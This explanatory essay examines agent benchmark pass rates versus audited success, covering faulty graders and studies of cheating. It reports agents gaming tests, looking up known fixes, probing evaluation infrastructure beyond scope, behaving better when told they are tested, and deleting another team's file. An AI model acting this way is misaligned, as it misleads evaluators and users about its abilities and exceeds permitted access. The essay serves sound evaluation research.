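# Should published agent results report audited success alongside pass rates?

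## What does a pass rate measure, and what does an audit add?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has a grader, an automatic check (often a set of software tests) that marks a run as a pass or a fail. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. Agent benchmarks typically report little else (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). In an audit, people or other models review the runs or the tasks themselves to check whether the grader's verdicts were right. Audited success is the share of runs that count as real successes after that check. During 2025 and 2026, auditors found agents that had passed without doing the task and graders that had rejected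 correct work, in some cases on the benchmarks that developers cite most.

### One task, from issue to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss shared code. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported problem, or "issue", and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from fail to pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this subset became a standard figure in model announcements.

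One of the 500 tasks concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the task in detail. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code repository as it stood before the fix. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's structure, ignores type hints. Type hints are notes in Python code that declare what kind of value a variable holds, such as text. The user gives a three-line example and asks for the diagram to show `a : String`.

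Finding the place to edit is a large part of the job, because the average SWE-bench repository has 438,000 lines and the average reference fix changes about 33 of them. The harness, the software around the model, sets prompts and limits and supplies tools for searching files, running commands and trying out edits. A transcript records everything the agent writes and does. The agent's final output is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

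The grader applies the patch and runs tests the agent has never seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. The others, a median of 51 per task in the original SWE-bench, check that nothing else broke. The run passes only if every test passes.

On the pylint task, many sound patches fail because the hidden tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, by name. The programmer who originally fixed the issue wrote that function, and its name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that handles type hints correctly but gives its function a different name fails with an import error.

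The pass rate is the share of all tasks that pass, but it depends on how unfinished runs are counted. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) planned 48 runs on GitHub issues, of which 40 finished and four passed. The pass rate is 8.3% if the eight unfinished runs are included and 10% if they are excluded.

A pass rate is "local" when the publisher of the result also ran the grader. Most pass rates in model announcements are local. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run by the SWE-bench team because its scores were not self-reported by the labs. Local set-ups differ more than the shared benchmark name suggests. The research organisation Epoch AI scores 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute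 NIST, ran 498 and at the time let agents go online to install software (NIST, *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*).

### Four cases

A run has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent did the task and whether the grader passed it. In a true pass, the agent did the task and the grader passed it. In a true fail, the agent did not do the task and the grader failed it. In a false pass, the agent did not do the task but the grader passed it. In a false fail, the agent did the task but the grader failed it, as happened with the correct pylint patch that had the "wrong" function name.

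A false pass is a run that the grader passes even though the agent did not do the task properly. CAISI found one in a run where OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug. Overlapping entries were causing an assertion, a check that halts the program when something is wrong, to fail. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the agent commented out the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

Some runs are harder to classify. In another CAISI case, OpenAI's o3 used its internet access to download the current version of the library and read how someone had already fixed the bug. A patch copied this way may be flawless, but whether the agent did the task depends on what the task was meant to measure. If it was meant to measure the ability to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, this run gives no evidence of that ability. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating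 as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. They separate solution contamination, in which the agent gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring rule without fulfilling the task. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives, and NIST's *Background* is explicit that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, not the model's. That seems right for measurement, since the score is equally misleading whether or not the agent "knew" it was cheating.

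### Three kinds of check

Reviewers can look for wrong verdicts by examining the task, the run, or the reactions of the people who would have to use the work.

In a task audit, reviewers examine the benchmark's instructions, environment and tests. They can see the flaw in the pylint task without a transcript, because the tests require a name that the issue leaves out. Task audits expose causes of both false fails and false passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists four groups of flaws that OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same design. Overly strict tests and prompts that omit requirements produce false fails, and misleading prompts can too. Tests with low coverage produce false passes because they let incomplete fixes through.

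Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a rigorous benchmark. Outcome validity holds when a positive verdict indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Their example of a violation is τ-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts the run as a success if the booking records stay unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set.

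A task audit cannot show how many verdicts in a given result are wrong, though. An agent might happen to name its function `get_annotation` and pass the pylint task fairly despite the flaw. Another might take a shortcut that no reviewer of the tests foresaw. Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmark design will never anticipate every such shortcut.

That requires a run audit, a check of what an agent did in a particular run, based on its transcript and output. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used models as reviewers. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving each reviewer model a rubric of known cheating risks for the benchmark, the full transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. The model returns the categories that apply, each with a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10.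 CAISI averaged the confidence over several reviewers, reported cases at 5 or above, and had people validate every successful cheat.

The transcript matters because the output can look the same whether an agent worked out the answer or copied it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, showed this experimentally by running agents under matched conditions. In one condition the agent could reach a source containing the correct answer, and in another a source with the same structure contained an incorrect value. In their main comparison, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct value than with the incorrect one, so a good part of the success came from copying whatever the source contained. A grader that checks only final answers would have counted all of that success as ability.

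A run audit can also find false fails, but only if somebody reads the failed runs. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher at Anthropic, the model's developer, then noticed that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", among other faults. After repairs, the score was 95%, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Anthropic switched to a less restrictive harness at the same time, so false fails don't account for the whole 53-point increase.

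Many audits of agent runs check only for problems that inflate the pass rate, so they can lower a score but never raise it. *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark built on a compiler-based software framework, had two model judges check all 1,393 runs for four such problems, including weakened tests and empty patches. The judges were not asked whether a patch was correct. *TensorBench* concludes that its figures are test-suite pass rates and, for two of the agents, rather loose upper bounds on task completion.

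Run audits can also miss contamination in the usual sense, where the model saw the fix during training. The model may write the fix from memory, and the transcript can look like competent work. Detecting this takes different methods from detecting that a model looked the answer up during the run.

The remaining check is whether a user would accept the result. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to adopt them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not work, which makes them false passes. Others fixed the issue but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, so it would be odd to call them false passes. Kirgis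 and colleagues distinguish between whether a score reflects capability and whether that capability is useful in practice. A user might also accept a result that the grader rejects. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and, by Anthropic's account, got the customer a better solution than the one the grader expected.

So the meaning of "audited success" depends on which check produced it. For the same runs, the number of patches that work can differ greatly from the number that maintainers would accept.

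### The arithmetic of the gap

Let $P$ be the pass rate, $f$ the share of passes that the audit overturns, and $m$ the share of fails that it reverses. Audited success $A$ consists of the passes that survive plus the fails that turn out to be good work:

$$A = P(1 - f) + (1 - P)m$$

The audit gap is the pass rate minus audited success. It equals $Pf - (1 - P)m$, where $P$ is the pass rate, $f$ is the share of passes that auditors overturn, and $m$ is the share of fails that they reverse. For example, if 700 of 1,000 runs pass, and auditors overturn 105 of those passes and reverse 60 of the 300 fails, then $P$ is 70%, $f$ is 15%, and $m$ is 20%.

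| | Audit: success | Audit: no success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| Grader: fail | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 655 | 345 | 1,000 |

Audited success is 65.5%, against a pass rate of 70%. The grader was wrong in 165 of the 1,000 runs, about one in six, but the gap is only 4.5 points because the 60 runs it wrongly failed offset 60 of the 105 it wrongly passed. An error rate of that size is plausible. The firm Datacurve found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

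The pass rate and audited success rate together still leave a wide range of possible grader error. In 1,000 runs, a pass rate of 70% and audited success of 65.5% could come from a grader that wrongly passed 45 runs and made no other mistakes, or from one that wrongly passed 345 and wrongly failed the other 300, for 645 errors. Even when the two rates are equal, the grader could have made no errors or many, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out.

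The gap also depends on the agent's pass rate. With $f$ at 15% and $m$ at 20%, an agent with a pass rate of 90% loses 11.5 points in the audit, while one with a pass rate of 30% gains 9.5. This is because a higher pass rate leaves more passes to overturn and fewer fails to reverse. In practice, $f$ and $m$ will also differ between agents, since some cheat more than others. If an audit checks only the passes, $m$ is zero by assumption. METR's main analysis works this way, based on a small check in which the grader had rejected valid work on one issue out of 27.

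Some publishers report a summary other than the plain pass rate, which changes how much each kind of error matters. Under pass@k, a common choice, a task counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts passes, so a single false pass is enough. Under the stricter pass^k, all $k$ attempts must pass, so one false fail makes the whole task count as unsolved. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-bench and concluded that agents' pass^5 results had been severely understated because of faulty and ambiguous tasks.

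Developers already know that pass rates need checking. Anthropic writes that it does not take evaluation scores "at face value" until someone has looked into the details and read some transcripts. But of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, eight came with no public acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. A publisher could print $P$ and $A$ side by side, or print $P$ with the two error rates. Readers can compute $A$ from $P$ and the error rates, but they can't compute the error rates from $P$ and $A$. Whether both figures, or the errors behind them, should be a normal part of a published agent result depends largely on how large $f$ and $m$ are on the benchmarks that people use.

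## How often do agents pass without doing the task?

Some false passes happen because weak tests accept an honest but faulty solution, and others happen because the agent cheats. Published estimates of cheating range from 0.1% of all runs on one benchmark to 63% of one model's successful runs on another. Most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted, which tools they gave the agents and which models they tested, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

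### Finding the answer, or satisfying the grader

Many popular benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved, such as a bug that programmers fixed years ago or a puzzle from a past hacking competition. An agent with web access can look for the published solution. Cutting off the web doesn't always help, because the answer may be in the test environment. NIST's examples include repository histories that run past the date of the bug and files left over from building the task. In one of CAISI's tests, agents found the solution in a configuration file.

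An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the agent must exploit a specific known flaw in a piece of software, but the grader checks only for an effect, such as the target server no longer responding. Several models produced the effect by generic means, without exploiting the flaw. On coding benchmarks, agents have added special cases that pass the tests but would be useless in the real program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many now use the term for answer-finding too.

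Some undeserved passes involve no cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates these "unearned passes" from reward hacking. In one run, the agent's answer contained claims absent from the material it had retrieved. In another, the agent put the tests it had written in the wrong file. The grader passed both, but nothing in the transcripts showed the agent exploiting a weakness. A cheating rate therefore covers only part of $f$, the share of passes that a full audit would overturn.

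### CAISI's lower bounds

CAISI searched transcripts it had already collected for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman report the share of all transcripts, passed or failed, in which an agent succeeded by cheating. The share was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2%.

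These percentages rest on very few cases. The Cybench figure comes from three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model attempted 498 tasks once, CAISI found two successful lookups, both by o3, and five gamed passes, all by o4-mini (1% of its runs). The CVE-Bench figure instead comes from a few tasks, out of only 15, that had loopholes several models found. So one model or a few badly built tasks can account for nearly all the cheating behind an average.

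Hamin and Edelman present the figures as lower bounds, for good reasons. CAISI's human check of each case protects against false accusations but doesn't find cases the search missed. The newest model in the Cybench data was GPT-5, from 2025.

CAISI also found that models tried to pass without doing the task far more often than they succeeded. Every model it tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a solution, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

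### The AI Security Institute counts attempts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study that covers only attempts to cheat. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the number of models as five. In each task, the agent must find a hidden string in a simulated environment while staying within a given scope and following a set of rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside the scope or broke a rule. A model read the transcripts and flagged such actions, and AISI treats the result as a lower bound because that monitor may miss some.

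AISI reports that all models try to cheat, but its staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheat has affected a published figure. Other evaluators may not do this work, and checking can't always make a result reliable. For example, AISI mentions that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

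An attempt to pass without doing the task can be a security risk even if it fails. One AISI task was impossible because staff had misconfigured it. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Asking the models afterwards was of little use, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time.

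### Dreadnode's 22 models

The highest estimate for a whole group of models comes from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt had no rule about cheating. The second told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading it from the test system. The third listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. All agents had web search. A model judged every transcript, a pattern-matching program looked for anything the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

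| Prompt | Runs analysed | Pass rate | Passed without cheating | Share of passes with cheating | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 506 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Rule against cheating | 483 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Rule with threat of failure | 506 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

(The middle row omits one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly ended its runs without doing anything.)

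Without a rule, 78 of 210 passes involved cheating, and the pass rate was 15 percentage points higher than the clean rate. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never tried to cheat, and it solved no tasks.

The 37.1% may include passes that the agents earned, or could have earned, on their own. Of the 167 runs with an attempt, 161 involved web lookups, and the first prompt left agents free to search. An agent that used the search tool it was given under that prompt arguably broke no rule. Reading a published walkthrough still spoils the measurement, but "cheating" is a strong word for it under those conditions, and AISI's definition might not cover it. Dreadnode also classified searches by their evident purpose. If an agent searched for the name of the competition a puzzle came from, the run counted as cheating even if the agent found no walkthrough. Some of those agents may then have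 solved the puzzle themselves.

The other two prompts provide a partial check on whether the cheated passes were beyond the models' abilities. Clean passes rose from 132 to 174 with a rule against cheating. They would have stayed about the same if the models had been unable to do any of the tasks they cheated on. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a rule, only eight of them cleanly, and 20 with the plain rule, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues say its first score was inflated 2.4 times, which is correct as a ratio of all passes to clean passes, but the model could evidently do most of those tasks. The same goes for GPT-5.4, their worst case at five times, which went from two clean passes to nine. Both increases are larger than the difference of about four tasks that they estimate chance alone can produce between two runs of the same model.

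So the 26.1% is a lower bound on ability under those conditions. Kouremetis and colleagues treat clean passes as the measure of real capability, which seems too strong. An audit can show that an agent looked up the answer, but not whether it could have solved the task otherwise.

Warnings reduce cheating. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 with the plain rule and to 11 with the threat. Kouremetis and colleagues also describe an earlier coding test in which Zhong and colleagues gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by violating the instructions. Stricter wording in that test cut the cheating rate from over 85% to as low as 1%.

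Warnings don't eliminate cheating, though. Under Dreadnode's strictest prompt, eight models still produced at least one cheated pass, and seven times a model mentioned the rule and then broke it. Web lookups fell from 161 runs to 25, but attempts to read the answer from the test system rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't probed the test system when there was no rule did so under the strictest one. The full paper does not support the claim in the company's blog version, also called *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), that warnings made four models cheat more, because its statistical tests could not distinguish those increases from noise.

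### Cursor seals the environment

An evaluator can remove the answer and rerun the benchmark instead of asking agents not to cheat. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, did this with SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, first had a model audit 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling it which runs had passed. The agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the transcripts and taken it from the repository's own history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

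Cursor then built a stricter harness that hid the repository's history until scoring and blocked network access, except to the registries agents need to install software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point.

The 63% and the 14-point drop give very different corrections to the same score. If an auditor rejects every pass in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix, audited success is about 32%. If the evaluator seals the environment and lets the model try again, its pass rate is 73%. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the model could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks on which it retrieved a fix, though it may have remembered some of those fixes from training, which sealing doesn't prevent. The 32% is the share of runs in which the agent passed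 by its own work, but the 73% is a much better estimate of how often it can do so when it has to.

The same pattern may explain an apparent conflict over Opus 4.6. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports a review by Datacurve, which found that about 25% of that model's passes on SWE-bench Pro drew on the repository history. The figure was about 18% for Opus 4.7, near 1% for Gemini models, and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Yet when Cursor sealed the history, Opus 4.6's score barely fell. Either the model mostly copied fixes it could have written itself, or the two set-ups differed in ways that changed its behaviour. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* confirms the leak. It describes agents using the same two channels, which the centre closed by changing its set-up.

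Cursor's restrictions must also have taken away some legitimate help. A programmer fixing a real bug would read documentation online and look through the project's past changes to see why the code is as it is, and the sealed agent could do neither. SWE-bench's maintainers made a narrower change, removing only the history that comes after the bug. The best evidence that losing legitimate help had little effect is Opus 4.6, whose score barely fell under the same restrictions. But Opus 4.8 might make better use of legitimate material than Opus 4.6 did, in which case part of its 14-point drop is not due to cheating. A run that hid only the known fix would settle this, but Jain reports none. He does accept that broad access is properly part of the task in some evaluations.

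Cursor has commercial reasons to publish such a result. It sells Composer, a model that competes with Opus, and the post recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Composer had the largest drop in the study, and Jain disowns its standard SWE-bench Pro score. The exact size of the gaps deserves more caution, because Cursor used copies of the SWE-bench environments from before the maintainers repaired them, and agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

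### When the submitter cheats

In all of these studies, the model did the cheating. On public leaderboards, the people who submit an agent can also cheat, by building a harness that already contains the answers. Stein, Brown and colleagues found both kinds of cheating in an April 2026 audit known as Meerkat. They examined 464 successful Cybench transcripts and found 16 (3.4%), spread over four models, in which the model had cheated, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. The audit also found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

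Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a text terminal, has published a list of such cases from its own leaderboard. It removed OpenBlock's agent OB-1, which contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised. It also removed QuantFlow's agent Pilot, which came with the tests for each task. QuantFlow said it had included them by accident. ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it put a solution from the internet into that file. This case is harder to classify because the agent fetched the solution itself, but in a step that its makers had designed. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs and announced a new submission process.

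A planted answer misleads leaderboard readers as much as a looked-up one, but it is evidence about the agent's developer rather than the model. If OB-1's score was false, OpenBlock was responsible, and the model inside the agent might have behaved well in a harness without planted answers. An estimate of how often models cheat should therefore exclude planted answers.

The estimate should also leave out demonstrations that a benchmark can be broken. Kouremetis and colleagues mention a team at Berkeley whose purpose-built agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. This proves that the grader was open to attack, but doesn't show how often ordinary agents attack it.

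### Why the estimates differ so much

Dreadnode's 506 runs without a rule give three rates that could each be a headline figure: agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, cheated and passed in 15.4% of runs, and cheated in 37.1% of the runs that passed. CAISI reports percentages of all logs, so its 0.3% on Cybench should be compared with the 15.4%, while Meerkat's 3.4% is a percentage of passes and should be compared with the 37.1%.

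Those comparisons still leave one fiftyfold and one elevenfold difference on tasks from the same benchmark. Tools probably explain a large part of this. Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool, whereas the agents that CAISI caught had to reach the web through general programming tools. CAISI also tested older models, and only its newest ones, o3 and GPT-5, found walkthroughs. In addition, CAISI counted successes that a person had confirmed, while Dreadnode counted signs of intent. Kouremetis and colleagues add that other evaluators may have had a rule against cheating in their standard prompts, which would have prevented some of it. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

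The choice of tasks can matter just as much, even within one evaluator's results. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

Whether the answer is available affects how often agents pass by looking it up, but hardly affects how often they try. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen coding problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched several places in turn, from the repository history to the rest of the file system. A sealed environment can therefore have a high attempt rate even though no agent finds an answer.

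Instructions and exposure to other agents' work can also change how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Results from a single agent may therefore be poor predictors of cheating in harnesses where many agents share their work.

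Every detector misses some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two shortcuts, a readable solution and readable tests, in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and records whether agents use them. Because the count doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement, it is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it doesn't cover any others.

Researchers disagree about whether better models cheat more. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do. At the highest effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, the drop in score in the sealed environment was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. But the same data show no such rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relation between capability and cheating across developers. Probably one family of models became more prone to cheating over three versions,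 and capability alone doesn't explain why. AISI points to details of how developers train their models. Gui argues that models learn to cheat in training environments that leak the answer. If so, developers could train them not to.

This evidence doesn't give a single value of $f$ that readers can apply to unaudited scores. A third or more of a model's passes can involve a looked-up answer when the tasks are public, the model has web access and no rule forbids looking up answers. A few percent seems more plausible when the evaluator has blocked these ways of finding answers, but that estimate rests mostly on the older models CAISI evaluated and on benchmarks with few loopholes.

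### Do the newest models cheat less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a December TechRadar article, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. One test, covering 20 models, measures how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks" by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

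InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places in the ranking.

Gray Swan's test measures more than false passes. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing boundaries the agent should respect, along with tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Such conduct is well worth measuring, but its rate can't be subtracted from a benchmark score. The comparison in the headlines is also with rival developers, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's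 and Anthropic's own models have improved.

Gray Swan has ties to the companies at the top of its table. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic and OpenAI among its platform's users, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as an OpenAI board member. Gray Swan also says every major frontier lab trusts it, which presumably includes some that did badly. These ties are a stronger reason to want a second measurement than to dismiss this one.

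*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a second measurement, from an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are scenarios built to tempt an agent into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, with nearly all the cheating in two environments, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. Both rates are well above Gray Swan's 4.1%, but peralice calls the measurement very tentative.

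In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves better when there are signs that its behaviour is being tested will look more honest in those tests than it is elsewhere. Gray Swan's test may be affected in the same way.

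An earlier low score did not carry over to a different setup. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on purpose-built tool tasks without internet access and recorded exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero. When Dreadnode gave the later Claude Sonnet 5 a search tool and no rule, the model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks.

peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had known flaws in its grader, with the target score raised so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. For anyone trying to interpret a pass rate, that one run is more relevant than the honeypots, because published scores come from ordinary benchmarks, and many of those have flawed graders too.

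## How often are the tests wrong or the answers already known?

An agent that never cheats can still be scored wrongly, because the tests may be faulty or the model may have learned the solution in training (contamination). OpenAI found flaws in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and later estimated that about 30% of those in SWE-Bench Pro are flawed. Most of these flaws make the grader reject good work, which lowers pass rates. Estimates from 2026 suggest that contamination raises coding agents' pass rates by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, though none of them cleanly separates the effect of memory from other factors.

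### The 2024 filter

SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from pull requests, where programmers write tests to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a warning with one exact wording when somebody uses that argument. The programmers settled on that wording in a discussion the agent can't see, so even an agent that guessed the need for a warning would almost certainly fail.

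To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python. They rated 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on whether the issue leaves out too much and on whether the tests reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers rated it 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of all tasks and to the issue text in 38.3%. One strict reviewer could exclude a task, so the true share of unfair tasks was probably lower, and OpenAI itself calls the filter overzealous.

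GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase is because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if impossible tasks had lowered the original scores.

Both rating questions were about false fails. Reviewers could note in a comment field that the tests were easy to pass without a real fix, but nobody asked them to check for this systematically. So the filter protected SWE-bench Verified much better against rejecting correct patches than against accepting incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct patch.

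### What the 59.4% refers to

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable model or person. These were the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. Progress on the benchmark had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

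The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote as a rate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails. The figure represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Those probably include few overly strict tests, since o3 passed them regularly, but they could easily include lax ones. A task whose tests accept incomplete fixes looks easy, so it would never have entered the sample.

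In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests enforce details of one particular implementation, as in the pylint task with its unmentioned function name. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One of these comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

According to the issue, the function misses the root $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For example, the answers returned by `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 but don't. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other problems with the same function, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often add the missing root correctly but fail the tests for the other two problems, which the issue doesn't mention.

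If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, an honest agent could score at most 83.6%, so the best models were already close to that limit. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro had the same faults

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the history of existing software projects. On the 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too.

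An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and earlier attempts by models. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

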